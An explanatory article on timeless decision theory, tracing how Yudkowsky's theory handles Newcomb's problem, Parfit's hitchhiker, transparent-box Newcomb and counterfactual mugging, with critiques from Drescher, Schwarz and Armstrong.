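# Counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and the limits of timeless decision theory

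## How timeless decision theory treats what an agent already knows

Timeless decision theory is a theory of rational choice that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2009. It deals mainly with situations in which somebody has predicted what an agent will do and already acted on the prediction. Three of these situations are especially hard tests of the theory. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once safely in town. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who can see a million dollars must decide whether to leave a further thousand behind. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a predictor asks for money from an agent who has just lost a coin toss. If the agent had won, the predictor would have handed over a large sum, but only to an agent who would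 have paid after losing.

In all three cases the agent learns something before choosing that seems to make paying pointless. According to Yudkowsky, timeless decision theory recommends paying in the first two cases, but he had no general theory that recommends paying in the third. The difference comes from how the theory treats known facts when an agent considers what would happen if it chose otherwise. The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with one box closed, is the easiest example for learning how the theory works.

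### Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, has already predicted the choice, and put the million in box B only if it predicted that the agent would take box B alone.

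| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. Omega has already left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

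Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. If Omega is right 99% of the time, taking box B alone is excellent news because it means the box is 99% likely to be full, so the act is worth $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth a 1% chance of the million plus the visible thousand, or $11,000. Taking one box is the better choice as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.05%.

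The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, that this is an unusual problem that rewards irrationality. They can also concede that it may be rational, before Omega makes its prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when it is time to choose.

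Evidential decision theory also gives a wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a single gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. Smoking is evidence of having the gene, so an agent following evidential decision theory abstains, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. An agent following causal decision theory smokes, which is the sensible choice. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent would smoke in this problem and take one box in Newcomb's.

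### Updating, precommitment and reflective consistency

Updating means revising probabilities after an observation, so that possibilities it rules out no longer affect the choice. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads gives tails a probability of zero, so any prize that depended on tails drops out of the expected-utility calculation. Most decision theories include updating without a defense of it because it is such an ordinary part of reasoning.

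Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time came. A follower of causal decision theory who hears about Newcomb's problem the day before Omega's prediction has an excellent reason to precommit to taking one box, because doing so will cause Omega to predict that choice. With a near-perfect Omega, this precommitment is worth almost $999,000. A day later, after Omega has made its prediction, the same precommitment has no value under causal decision theory.

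A decision theory is reflectively consistent if its followers, foreseeing a problem, would not wish to replace it with another theory. Causal decision theory fails this test on Newcomb's problem. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 August 2009, Yudkowsky called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". On this view, an agent that needs to precommit is using the wrong decision rule.

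Letting the agent rewrite itself does not fully repair the fault either. Yudkowsky's post of the following day, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, describes an agent that starts with causal decision theory and reconsiders its decision rule at 7 a.m. The agent would adopt the timeless rule for every case in which its source code has a physical effect after 7 a.m., and keep the causal rule for predictors who had examined it earlier. The cut-off looks arbitrary from outside, but the agent's original causal rule gives it no reason to change it, because changing the rule now cannot cause an earlier Omega to have acted differently.

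### Why a causal graph needs a node for an abstract result

Yudkowsky kept most of causal decision theory but changed what the agent treats itself as controlling. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the rule as choosing "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The logical output is the result of the agent's decision computation, treated as one fact wherever that computation is run or predicted. Speaking of controlling an abstract fact is odd, and the argument for doing so begins with some rules about causal graphs.

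A causal graph, as formalized by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents each variable as a node and has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A node's value depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and on its own random background factor. It follows that if neither of two events causes the other, an observer who knows the state of all their common causes and nothing about their joint effects should treat the events as independent.

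The rule works as it should when two envelopes hold copies of the same letter and one is sent to Mars and the other to Venus. For someone who has not read the letter, the contents are correlated, so opening the Mars envelope reveals what the Venus envelope holds. Someone who watched the letter being written already knows what both envelopes contain, so for them no correlation remains.

Suppose two calculators are sent instead, one to Mars and one to Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Before launch, an engineer inspects every part of both machines but does not do the multiplication. The engineer then knows the complete physical state of both machines, and therefore every physical common cause, so the rule implies that the displays should be independent. But they remain correlated in the engineer's mind. On learning that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, the engineer will immediately conclude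 that the Venus calculator does too.

Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of 123 × 456 and making it a parent of both displays. The node represents the engineer's uncertainty about the result, and it behaves much like a physical cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, anyone would treat the displays as noisy evidence about one underlying answer.

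The same reasoning applies to an agent and its predictor. Suppose the agent has read its own source code and Omega's, which contains a copy of the agent's code and an instruction to simulate it. The agent still does not know what it will decide. Its act and Omega's prediction therefore remain correlated, even though neither causes the other and the agent has already inspected every physical common cause. The causal graph is missing a parent of both the act and the prediction, which is the agent's logical output.

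The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an older argument for taking both boxes. Ellery Eells held that even evidential decision theory recommends this once the agent reflects on its evidence. He argued that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, so an agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. This argument can fail because, as the calculators show, an agent can know everything that goes into a computation without knowing what comes out.

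Yudkowsky also responded to the criticism that the theory assumes its conclusion by stipulating that all instances of a computation change together. He argued convincingly that anyone who draws Newcomb's problem as a causal graph, and follows the rules of such graphs, needs the extra node. But a causal decision theorist could accept the node and still evaluate physical acts while holding the logical output fixed. To justify treating a choice as setting the node, Yudkowsky relied on the premise that nobody can observe a counterfactual, so theorists may construe counterfactuals in whichever way yields a winning decision theory. Readers who think there is a fact about what an act would bring about, independent of which agents get rich, will reject this step.

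### The formula and the rule on downstream facts

Both August posts give the theory as a single formula. In slightly adapted notation, the agent chooses the action A with the highest value of

Σ over outcomes O of: Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The sum is an ordinary expected utility: the worth of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The unusual parts are inside the probability.

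"This computation" is the formula itself. The agent asks what would follow if the calculation it is now carrying out returned A, and Yudkowsky uses a device from the logician Kurt Gödel to let the formula refer to itself. The boxed arrow marks a counterfactual. To compute it by Pearl's method, the agent sets a node in the graph to a chosen value, deletes the arrows into that node, and recalculates the nodes downstream. "Rest of the universe" stands for what the agent knows about everything else, including the initial state of its own computation.

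The surgery prevents a specific error in comparing actions. Take an agent with seven possible actions, where action 1 is worth 1, action 2 is worth 2, and so on. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, the agent considers action 6 and reasons, "I always pick the best action, so if I picked action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7." This is a sound inference from evidence, but it is useless for comparing options. Cutting the arrows into the logical output blocks it, because the agent can no longer reason backwards from its choice to the reasons for it.

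Causal decision theory also uses surgery, but on the physical act, which cuts the act off from the source code that produced it and so from Omega's prediction. An agent who thinks box B has an even chance of being full will value taking both boxes at $501,000, then take both and almost certainly get $1,000. Yudkowsky regards this as a false prediction within the calculation, a problem separate from any dispute about what is rational.

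*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* requires the agent to take downstream facts, which are those that depend on its logical output, and "recompute what they would have been" under each option, even if it already knows them. This rule is not obvious from the formula, because the vertical bar suggests that the agent holds fixed everything it knows, including anything it has already seen Omega do. The agent does hold all other observed facts fixed. These include the causes of the decision, such as the agent's own desires, and events unconnected to the decision, such as the fall of a fair coin.

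Ordinary counterfactual reasoning also recomputes facts that a person can see. Someone who has switched on a light and asks what would have happened had they left the switch alone concludes that the room would be dark, even though they can see that it is light. They do not conclude that the weather outside would be different, because the weather does not depend on the switch. The new part of Yudkowsky's rule is that it treats some past events as depending on the agent's choice.

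In Newcomb's problem, the agent first sets its logical output to "take box B only". Its physical act, Omega's earlier prediction and the contents of box B all depend on that output. If Omega is right 99% of the time, this option has an expected value of $990,000. The agent then sets the output to "take both" and recalculates all three. Omega very probably predicted two boxes, so box B is very probably empty, and the expected value is $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, without needing a precommitment or supposing that its act changes the past.

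The figures match those of evidential decision theory, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. In that problem, the gene is causally prior to the decision. An agent who knows that it likes cigarettes has already learned whatever that liking reveals about the gene, and the surgery then prevents any further inference from the choice to its causes. The probability of cancer is the same for both options, so the agent smokes. Yudkowsky's formulation of the theory does not cover agents that cannot observe their own utility functions.

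In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent has not looked inside box B, so the recalculation never contradicts anything it has seen. In the harder cases, the agent has seen a fact that the recalculation might contradict, and the rule gives different results depending on whether that fact lies downstream of the agent's decision.

### What Yudkowsky published and what he left out

In July 2009, Yudkowsky wrote in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* that a proper account of the theory would take a long sequence of posts, which was not a priority unless someone offered to let him do a PhD thesis on it. On 13 August, Wei Dai saw "little hope" of early publication and proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation. This was the starting point of updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky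 published his two explanatory posts within a week. His long 2010 report, *Timeless Decision Theory*, repeated the calculator argument with machines in Mongolia and on Neptune computing 678 × 987, and drew the graph for Newcomb's problem with a node for the "Platonic" output of the agent's computation.

The July post had already limited the theory to cases in which other agents' decisions depend only on the agent's own choice. Omega, for example, responds to whether the agent takes one box, not to the reasoning behind that choice. A reader's comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a case outside that limit. Someone must submit a program to play a single round of a game in which mutual cooperation gives each side 5, mutual defection gives each side 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The other programs follow timeless decision theory.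 They know the submitted program's code, but cannot tell whether they are facing it or one another. If the submitted program follows causal decision theory, the others still do best by cooperating, which gives them an expected 2.5 rather than the 1 they would get by defecting. The submitted program defects and gets 6, whereas a program that followed timeless decision theory would get 5. A follower of timeless decision theory would therefore submit a program that follows causal decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that the case lies outside the class for which he claimed reflective consistency, because the other programs respond to how the submitted program decides as well as to what it does.

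The 2010 report never formally states the algorithm. In Section 12, "The timeless decision procedure", Yudkowsky postpones the formal presentation, saying that it needs extra steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an act should still look best on the assumption that one has chosen it. Section 13 ends the report without supplying the steps or the algorithm. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Open Thread September, Part 3* (2010) noticed the gap, skipped to the end of the copy then in circulation, and found a note that the manuscript "was cut off here". The note was removed from a tidier copy.

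The report also gives no prior probabilities for the outputs of computations, so it does not settle how likely an agent should think each answer is before working it out. Yudkowsky calls its treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". More generally, the August posts offer no procedure for building a graph when one computation depends on another, resembles it only roughly, or reasons about it without running it, a gap openly acknowledged in the posts. In philosophical examples, the story usually determines the graph. In other cases, a person has to draw it, and two people who disagree about what depends on the agent's output can apply the same formula and reach opposite recommendations.

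## Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The desert case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert with only one other driver in it. He offers the driver a large reward for a lift home, but can pay it only on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

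Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do, so he could not get home simply by deciding to keep his promise.

Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, on which each person has one supremely rational aim, that their own life go as well as possible. He used the desert case to show that this theory can be indirectly self-defeating, because the lives of people who never act against their own interests may go worse than the lives of people who sometimes do. He did not think this refuted the theory, since it implies that such people should become trustworthy if they can. If they stay as they are and suffer for it, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

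On the self-interest theory, it is rational to become disposed to pay, but actually paying is still irrational. Causal decision theorists can say the same about taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which paying is itself rational.

### The traveller's choice in town

Yudkowsky's July 2009 version has higher stakes. The traveller is dying of thirst, and both people are perfectly selfish. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions, and he asks to be paid $100 once they reach town. Yudkowsky's later account, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* on the online encyclopedia Arbital, raises the fare to $1,000. If the traveller's life is worth $1,000,000, the sums match those in Newcomb's problem.

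The philosopher Preston Greene explained in *Rationality and Success* (2013) what else the story requires. The traveller must care only about getting home cheaply, not about keeping promises, and must have no way to make the payment binding before the drive. The driver must have no way to impose a penalty of $1,000 or more afterwards. Greene also argued that the blushing is incidental. A driver who can read the traveller's beliefs or intentions still has to worry that they will change on the way. The driver needs a reliable prediction of what the traveller will do in town, which makes this a variant of Newcomb's problem.

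Once the traveller is in town, the three theories value the options as follows, assuming that the driver never makes a mistake.

| Theory | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Evidential decision theory | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Timeless decision theory | $999,000 | $0 |

A causal agent reasons that nothing it does in town can put it back in the desert, so it keeps the $1,000. An evidential agent also keeps the money. Paying would be strong evidence of rescue if the agent were still unsure of it, but the agent can already see that it is in town, so paying would add no evidence. In the desert, both agents can foresee that they will refuse to pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die.

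A timeless agent treats its logical output as determining both what it does in town and what the driver reads in its face. It therefore treats the rescue as depending on that output, even though it can see that it is already in town. If its output were "pay", the driver would have rescued it, and it would survive but lose the fare. If its output were "refuse", the driver would have seen this and left it to die in the desert. The agent prefers the first outcome, so it pays.

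Paying can be the better policy even if the driver sometimes misjudges travellers. Greene illustrates the problem with a 90% chance of rescue for travellers who would pay and a 10% chance for those who would not. With these figures, being a traveller who pays has an expected value of $899,100, while being one who refuses has an expected value of $100,000. If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller, paying is the better policy whenever that accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

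### A million dollars in plain sight

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker if the agent can see into both boxes. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the amounts are unchanged, and Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will take box B alone after seeing that it is full. The agent sees the million. Being in town corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the fare corresponds to leaving the thousand behind.

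Greene traces the idea to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who let the subject open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra thousand. They used this variant to defend causal decision theory against the argument that one-boxers end up richer, because evidential agents also end up poor when they see what is in the box before choosing.

Causal and evidential decision theory each recommend taking both boxes, because the agent can see that the million is there and the thousand is extra. When an evidential agent imagines taking both, it concludes that Omega has made a mistake, rather than doubting that the million is there. A good predictor foresees this choice, so agents of either kind very rarely find the million in the box.

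The timeless agent recomputes the contents of box B. Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, and that the agent would take both boxes if it found box B empty. Leaving the thousand when box B is full is then worth $990,010, because it gives the agent a 99% chance of the million and a 1% chance of finding the box empty and taking the thousand. Taking both boxes is worth $11,000, as in the ordinary problem, so the agent leaves the thousand.

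According to Arbital, timeless decision theory gets the best possible result here without being updateless, but not on every problem of this type. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a troublesome case in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). He was challenging a proposed test for dependence, under which one computation depends on another if supposing the output of one lets the agent infer the output of the other. In his case, a predictor runs an infallible simulation of the agent and checks whether some remote digit of pi is zero.

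Suppose the predictor fills the box when exactly one of these is true: the simulated agent leaves the thousand, or the digit is zero. An agent looking at a full box can reason, "If I leave the thousand, the digit must not be zero. If I take it, the digit must be zero. The box is full either way, so I should take both." But agents who reason like this find the box full only 10% of the time and receive $101,000 on average, while agents who would leave the thousand find it full 90% of the time and receive $900,100 on average. The test fails because it treats a digit of pi as something the agent's choice can determine.

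### Drescher's noisy predictor and the empty box

An earlier problem, from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, is more demanding. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take box B alone whether the box looked full or empty, and its predictions are wrong 1% of the time. The agent therefore needs a policy, an action for each thing it might see. There are four possible policies, and the table uses the names from Dawn Drescher's *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2022).

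| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Chance that box B is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes B only | Takes B only | 99% | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | Takes both | Takes both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Conformist | Takes B only | Takes both | 1% | $10,990 |
| Rebel | Takes both | Takes B only | 1% | $10,010 |

The conformist policy does slightly worse than always taking both boxes. Omega rewards only agents who would leave the $1,000 whether the other box is full or empty, so the conformist gives up $1,000 in the rare case that it is full and gets nothing in return.

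About one in a hundred one-boxers will find box B empty. Such an agent can still take the thousand from box A, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend doing so. A timeless agent has to recompute the contents of box B, which depend on what the agent would do and on whether Omega makes a mistake. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether Omega makes a mistake. But the rule on downstream facts can be applied in two ways that lead to different advice. Both assume that the agent would leave the thousand if it saw a full box.

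One way is to draw Omega's error again for each option, with a 1% chance of error each time. If the agent leaves the thousand when it sees an empty box, it has the one-boxer's policy, which is worth $990,000. If it takes both boxes, it has the conformist's policy, which is worth $10,990. On this calculation, the agent should leave the thousand, even though it then gets nothing.

The other way is to treat the mistake as a fixed fact. An agent that expects to leave the thousand can explain the empty box only by a mistake. If that mistake is fixed, leaving the thousand is worth $0, because box B would still be empty. The agent should now take both, which is worth at least $1,000 and may even be worth $1,000,000 if the same mistake would have led Omega to fill the box for a conformist.

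This advice is unstable, however. An agent that expects to take both boxes sees exactly what a correct Omega would have left for it, so it infers that Omega made no mistake. If the agent holds Omega's correctness fixed, leaving the thousand is worth $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,000. The agent should therefore leave the thousand, but once it expects to do that, the reasoning starts over.

Yudkowsky's published account doesn't settle which calculation is right. Pearl's standard method for counterfactuals favors a fixed mistake, because it uses the evidence to estimate the background factors and then holds them fixed. This is awkward for timeless decision theory even when the box is full. With Arbital's Omega, an agent that expects to leave the thousand infers that Omega was right, and the calculation recommends leaving it, while an agent that expects to take both infers that Omega made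 a mistake, and the calculation recommends taking both. Timeless decision theory therefore recommends leaving the thousand when the box is full only if the mistake is drawn afresh, Omega never errs, or the agent already expects to leave the thousand.

Drescher holds that it is rational to give up the thousand even when the box is empty. In his view, the agent should use the odds that applied before it looked, even though it can work out that the chance event went against it. This agrees with the fresh draw and makes the empty-box case closely similar to counterfactual mugging. It also goes beyond recomputing downstream facts, because the agent sets aside what it has learned about something its choice doesn't influence.

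### Schwarz's objection

Many philosophers think the agent looking at a full box should obviously take the extra thousand. Functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, gives the same answer as its predecessor here, which is to leave the thousand. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory and published the criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Schwarz called the recommendation "insane". The agent can see the million, and nothing it does will make the money disappear. Schwarz considers it irrelevant to the choice what the box would have contained if the theory had recommended something else.

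Defenders reply that agents who would take both boxes rarely see a full one. Suppose that Arbital's Omega faces two groups of 100 agents and is wrong about exactly one agent in each. Agents in the first group always take both boxes, while agents in the second leave the $1,000 behind only when the other box is full. In the first group, one agent finds a full box and receives $1,001,000, and the other 99 receive $1,000 each, for an average of $11,000. In the second group, 99 agents receive $1,000,000 each and one receives $1,000, for an average of $990,010.

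The same figures can support Schwarz. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one. Agents who see an empty box all get $1,000. Agents who always take both boxes therefore do at least as well as the others in each situation, but far worse overall, because they so seldom see a full box.

A commenter made the defenders' point under Schwarz's post in January 2019, adding that with an infallible predictor nobody could take both boxes after seeing a full one. Schwarz answered that the examples assumed a fallible predictor. He accepted that purely selfish agents often do better on average across a population if they follow functional decision theory. But he preferred to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He conceded that there was no way to prove this test was better.

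So the two sides agree about who gets rich. The reply doesn't show that Schwarz is wrong about an agent who is already looking at the money, since Schwarz never denied that such agents are rare. But a weakness of Schwarz's test is that it ignores how a decision problem came about, so a situation that a two-boxer meets 1% of the time counts as much as the one it meets the other 99%.

Schwarz also suggested building agents that do well by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agents care about. For example, a causal agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. The same remedy works for the hitchhiker, because a traveller who would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise will pay under any of the three theories. Schwarz accepted that an agent built this way would still take both transparent boxes, but thought that such situations practically never arise. That is a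 fair answer for someone designing agents for the real world, but it doesn't tell a perfectly selfish traveller what to do.

### Predicting what happens in front of a box that is never full

If Omega never errs, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. Omega must still predict what this agent would do in front of a full box, and it is hard to say what would happen in a situation that the problem rules out.

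The agent can be treated as a program that Omega runs with the input "box B is full". The program returns an answer whether or not the input is true, just as a calculator will add up a bill for groceries that nobody bought. If the answer is "take both", Omega leaves the real box empty, so the real agent sees an empty box and there is no contradiction. The post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* states the problem in this conditional form, with a perfect predictor asking what the agent would do if it saw the million. The post is about an alternative approach in which the agent has to forget that it has seen the full box, and describes this as shaky.

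Omega cannot guarantee that box B will be full if the agent in fact takes it alone and empty otherwise, because a rebel who takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty would prove Omega wrong either way. The difficulty goes away if Omega predicts only what the agent would do on seeing box B full. The rebel then finds box B empty, takes it alone and gets nothing. Drescher has defended this result as consistent with the rules, which never required an empty box to indicate what the agent does next.

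Arbital avoids the puzzle by making Omega slightly fallible, so that an agent in front of a full box can consider taking both without imagining something impossible. Arbital also describes an odd way to exploit the visible prediction. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to leave the thousand only if the S&P 500 share index rises. A full box is then a forecast that the market will rise, so the agent can buy call options before carrying out its plan and could make far more than the million in the box.

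Defenders have also replied to Schwarz by treating the prediction as a simulation. In May 2020 a commenter relayed a suggestion that an agent facing such a choice may be only a hypothetical version of itself. Schwarz replied that nobody can make themselves merely hypothetical by how they choose. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, develops a similar idea in response to a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. In MacAskill's case, an agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box and can pay $100 to take the right-hand box instead. A nearly perfect predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. Functional decision theory, as MacAskill applies it, recommends taking the left-hand box. The post argues that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation,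 and that if the simulated agent takes the left-hand box, the real one will find no bomb in it.

With transparent boxes, this means that an agent looking at a full box might be the simulation, and its choice might determine whether the real box contains anything. But the argument supports timeless decision theory less than it seems to, because causal decision theory also recommends leaving the thousand if the agent cares about what its real counterpart receives and thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand. A simulated agent's choice causally affects the contents of the real box.

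A commenter on the 2025 post raised a more serious difficulty by supposing that the predictor analyses the agent's brain without running a simulation. The agent then has no particular reason to think that it might be a copy, yet functional decision theory apparently gives the same advice. Another commenter thought MacAskill had applied the theory wrongly, but agreed that it does not require an agent to wonder whether it is in a simulation. If so, the case for leaving the thousand has to rest on the claim that the contents of the box depend on the agent's logical output, a claim Schwarz considers irrelevant to the choice.

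## Counterfactual mugging and the disputed answer of timeless decision theory

A traveller safe in town and an agent looking at a full box have both seen something that depends on what they would do. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has seen the result of a fair coin toss, which does not depend on what the agent would do.

### Omega's request

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent knows that all of this is true.

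Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it had no chance to precommit by, for example, signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega. Such a contract would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Omega will never come back, so the agent cannot pay in the hope of winning a later toss. Nesov also made the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of reality under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the toss were truly random, it would come out both ways in different branches, and an agent who paid might be earning $10,000 for a real counterpart.

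A commenter's everyday version shows why these conditions matter. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and one of the last two tickets is the winner. A householder is out when the seller calls, so a neighbour, Bob, buys one on the householder's behalf. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One reader thought the householder owed Bob the money. Others pointed out that nothing in the story makes the prize depend on a willingness to repay Bob, and that his friendship is worth keeping, whereas Nesov's agent has no friendship with Omega to protect.

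Before the toss, the agent would have valued its two policies as follows.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, only the tails column applies. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is a poor predictor. If Omega is right with probability a, both about agents who would pay and about agents who would refuse, the expected value of paying is $5,000 × a − $50 and that of refusing is $5,000 × (1 − a). Paying is better whenever a exceeds 50.5%. At 51%, for example, an agent who would pay can expect $2,500, and one who would refuse can expect $2,450.

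### Earlier versions

In July 2009, Yudkowsky presented the problem with a $1,000 request and a $1,000,000 prize, and at first credited it to Drescher's *Good and Real*. According to a correction in the post, Nesov invented it independently, and the book contains a related puzzle, the one about the noisy predictor and the empty box. Drescher agreed the two cases were close and thought Nesov's was cleaner. In Nesov's version, Omega tells the agent how the chance event turned out, whereas Drescher's agent has to infer it.

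An older version of counterfactual mugging comes from Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described it in a blog post that Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 30 May 2007. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can give the beggar a penny, and the god gives a gold coin only to a traveller who would have given a beggar the penny. Von Korff proposed that an agent should choose the plan for all its future decisions that has the highest expected utility now, then stick to it. A selfish traveller who did this would give the penny.

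Paying is much harder to defend in Nesov's problem than in Von Korff's. Von Korff's traveller faces the same gamble every day and can expect to meet gods as well as beggars, whereas Nesov's agent meets Omega once and has already lost the coin toss.

### Why the coin stays at tails

Under the rule in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a timeless agent recomputes only what depends on its decision. The coin result doesn't, because Omega asks for money only after the coin has landed tails. The agent therefore treats the coin as tails whether it considers paying or refusing.

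Omega's prediction depends on the agent's output, so the agent recomputes it for each option. If the output were "refuse", Omega would have predicted a refusal. But Omega uses the prediction only after heads, so with the coin fixed at tails, the prediction doesn't affect what the agent receives. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent pays because the rescue itself depends on its output.

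A timeless agent takes account of a version of itself that never existed if that version's choice affects what the agent will actually receive. A commenter on *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, a LessWrong post about a similar dilemma, proposed a game in which Omega tosses a coin and the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against the version of itself that would have seen the other side. Omega knows what that version would have chosen and uses that choice to set the real agent's payoff. Another commenter first thought that a timeless agent would defect, but withdrew this after a reply. The agent's output also determines what the counterfactual version does. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 5 and mutual defection pays 1. If both versions run the same computation, the agent gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Nesov's problem is harder for the agent because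 its choice can win a prize only in a situation that never arose.

Yudkowsky recognised the gap in July 2009, writing, "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'". He nevertheless considered paying the only reflectively consistent answer. An agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, because at Yudkowsky's stakes each offer is worth $499,500 on average before the toss. He lacked a formal rule for deciding as if the agent did not know the result of the toss, and then acting on that decision when it did know. One reader, who had assumed that timeless decision theory already covered the case, spent four hours trying to write a formalism that would, then gave up for the time being. A month later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* said that Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved the problem with updateless decision theory.

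Counterfactual mugging also seems to be one of the problems Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory for, since Omega cares only whether the agent would pay, not how it reasons.

### Armstrong's two graphs

In 2012, the researcher Stuart Armstrong drew causal graphs to find exactly where timeless decision theory goes wrong. He used Yudkowsky's stakes but kept tails as the losing side.

The first graph represents the problem before anyone knows how the coin landed. The agent's decision algorithm is a parent of both its real decision and the simulated decision that Omega consults. A separate node always feeds "tails" into the simulation, because Omega wants to know what the agent would do after tails, however the real coin lands. Most of the nodes just pass values along, so Armstrong reduced the graph to three nodes, with the coin and the decision algorithm as parents of the money the agent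 ends up with. The coin is fair, so an algorithm that pays has an expected value of $499,500 and one that refuses has an expected value of zero.

In the second graph, the coin node is fixed at tails. Paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses nothing, so the agent should refuse. Armstrong found nothing in this graph to indicate that refusing was a mistake.

The two graphs differ only in what the agent knows about the coin. Armstrong concluded that the trouble comes from updating, and suspected that causal graphs are poorly suited to showing why. The second graph records tails as a fact about the world, but cannot show that the agent has only just learned it.

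A timeless agent who heard about the deal before the toss would use the first graph and want to precommit to paying. Wanting to precommit is the same fault that Yudkowsky found in causal decision theory.

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent's answer depends on when Omega reveals how the coin landed. If Omega explains the deal and finds out whether the agent would pay before revealing the result, the agent decides while the coin is still uncertain and agrees to pay. If Omega reveals the result first, the agent refuses. The theory can give both answers without contradicting itself because the two situations have different causal graphs, but Nesov's agent is always in the second one.

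### Is the theory wrong or unfinished?

Yudkowsky never published the formal algorithm for timeless decision theory, so the theory arguably has no definite answer to counterfactual mugging. In *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (November 2010), Bongo asked LessWrong readers for a simple yes or no. According to one reply, the theory was underspecified, and Nesov thought it could be set up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical. According to another, most people regarded the problem as a good argument for updateless decision theory, but nobody had formally worked out where the two theories agree.

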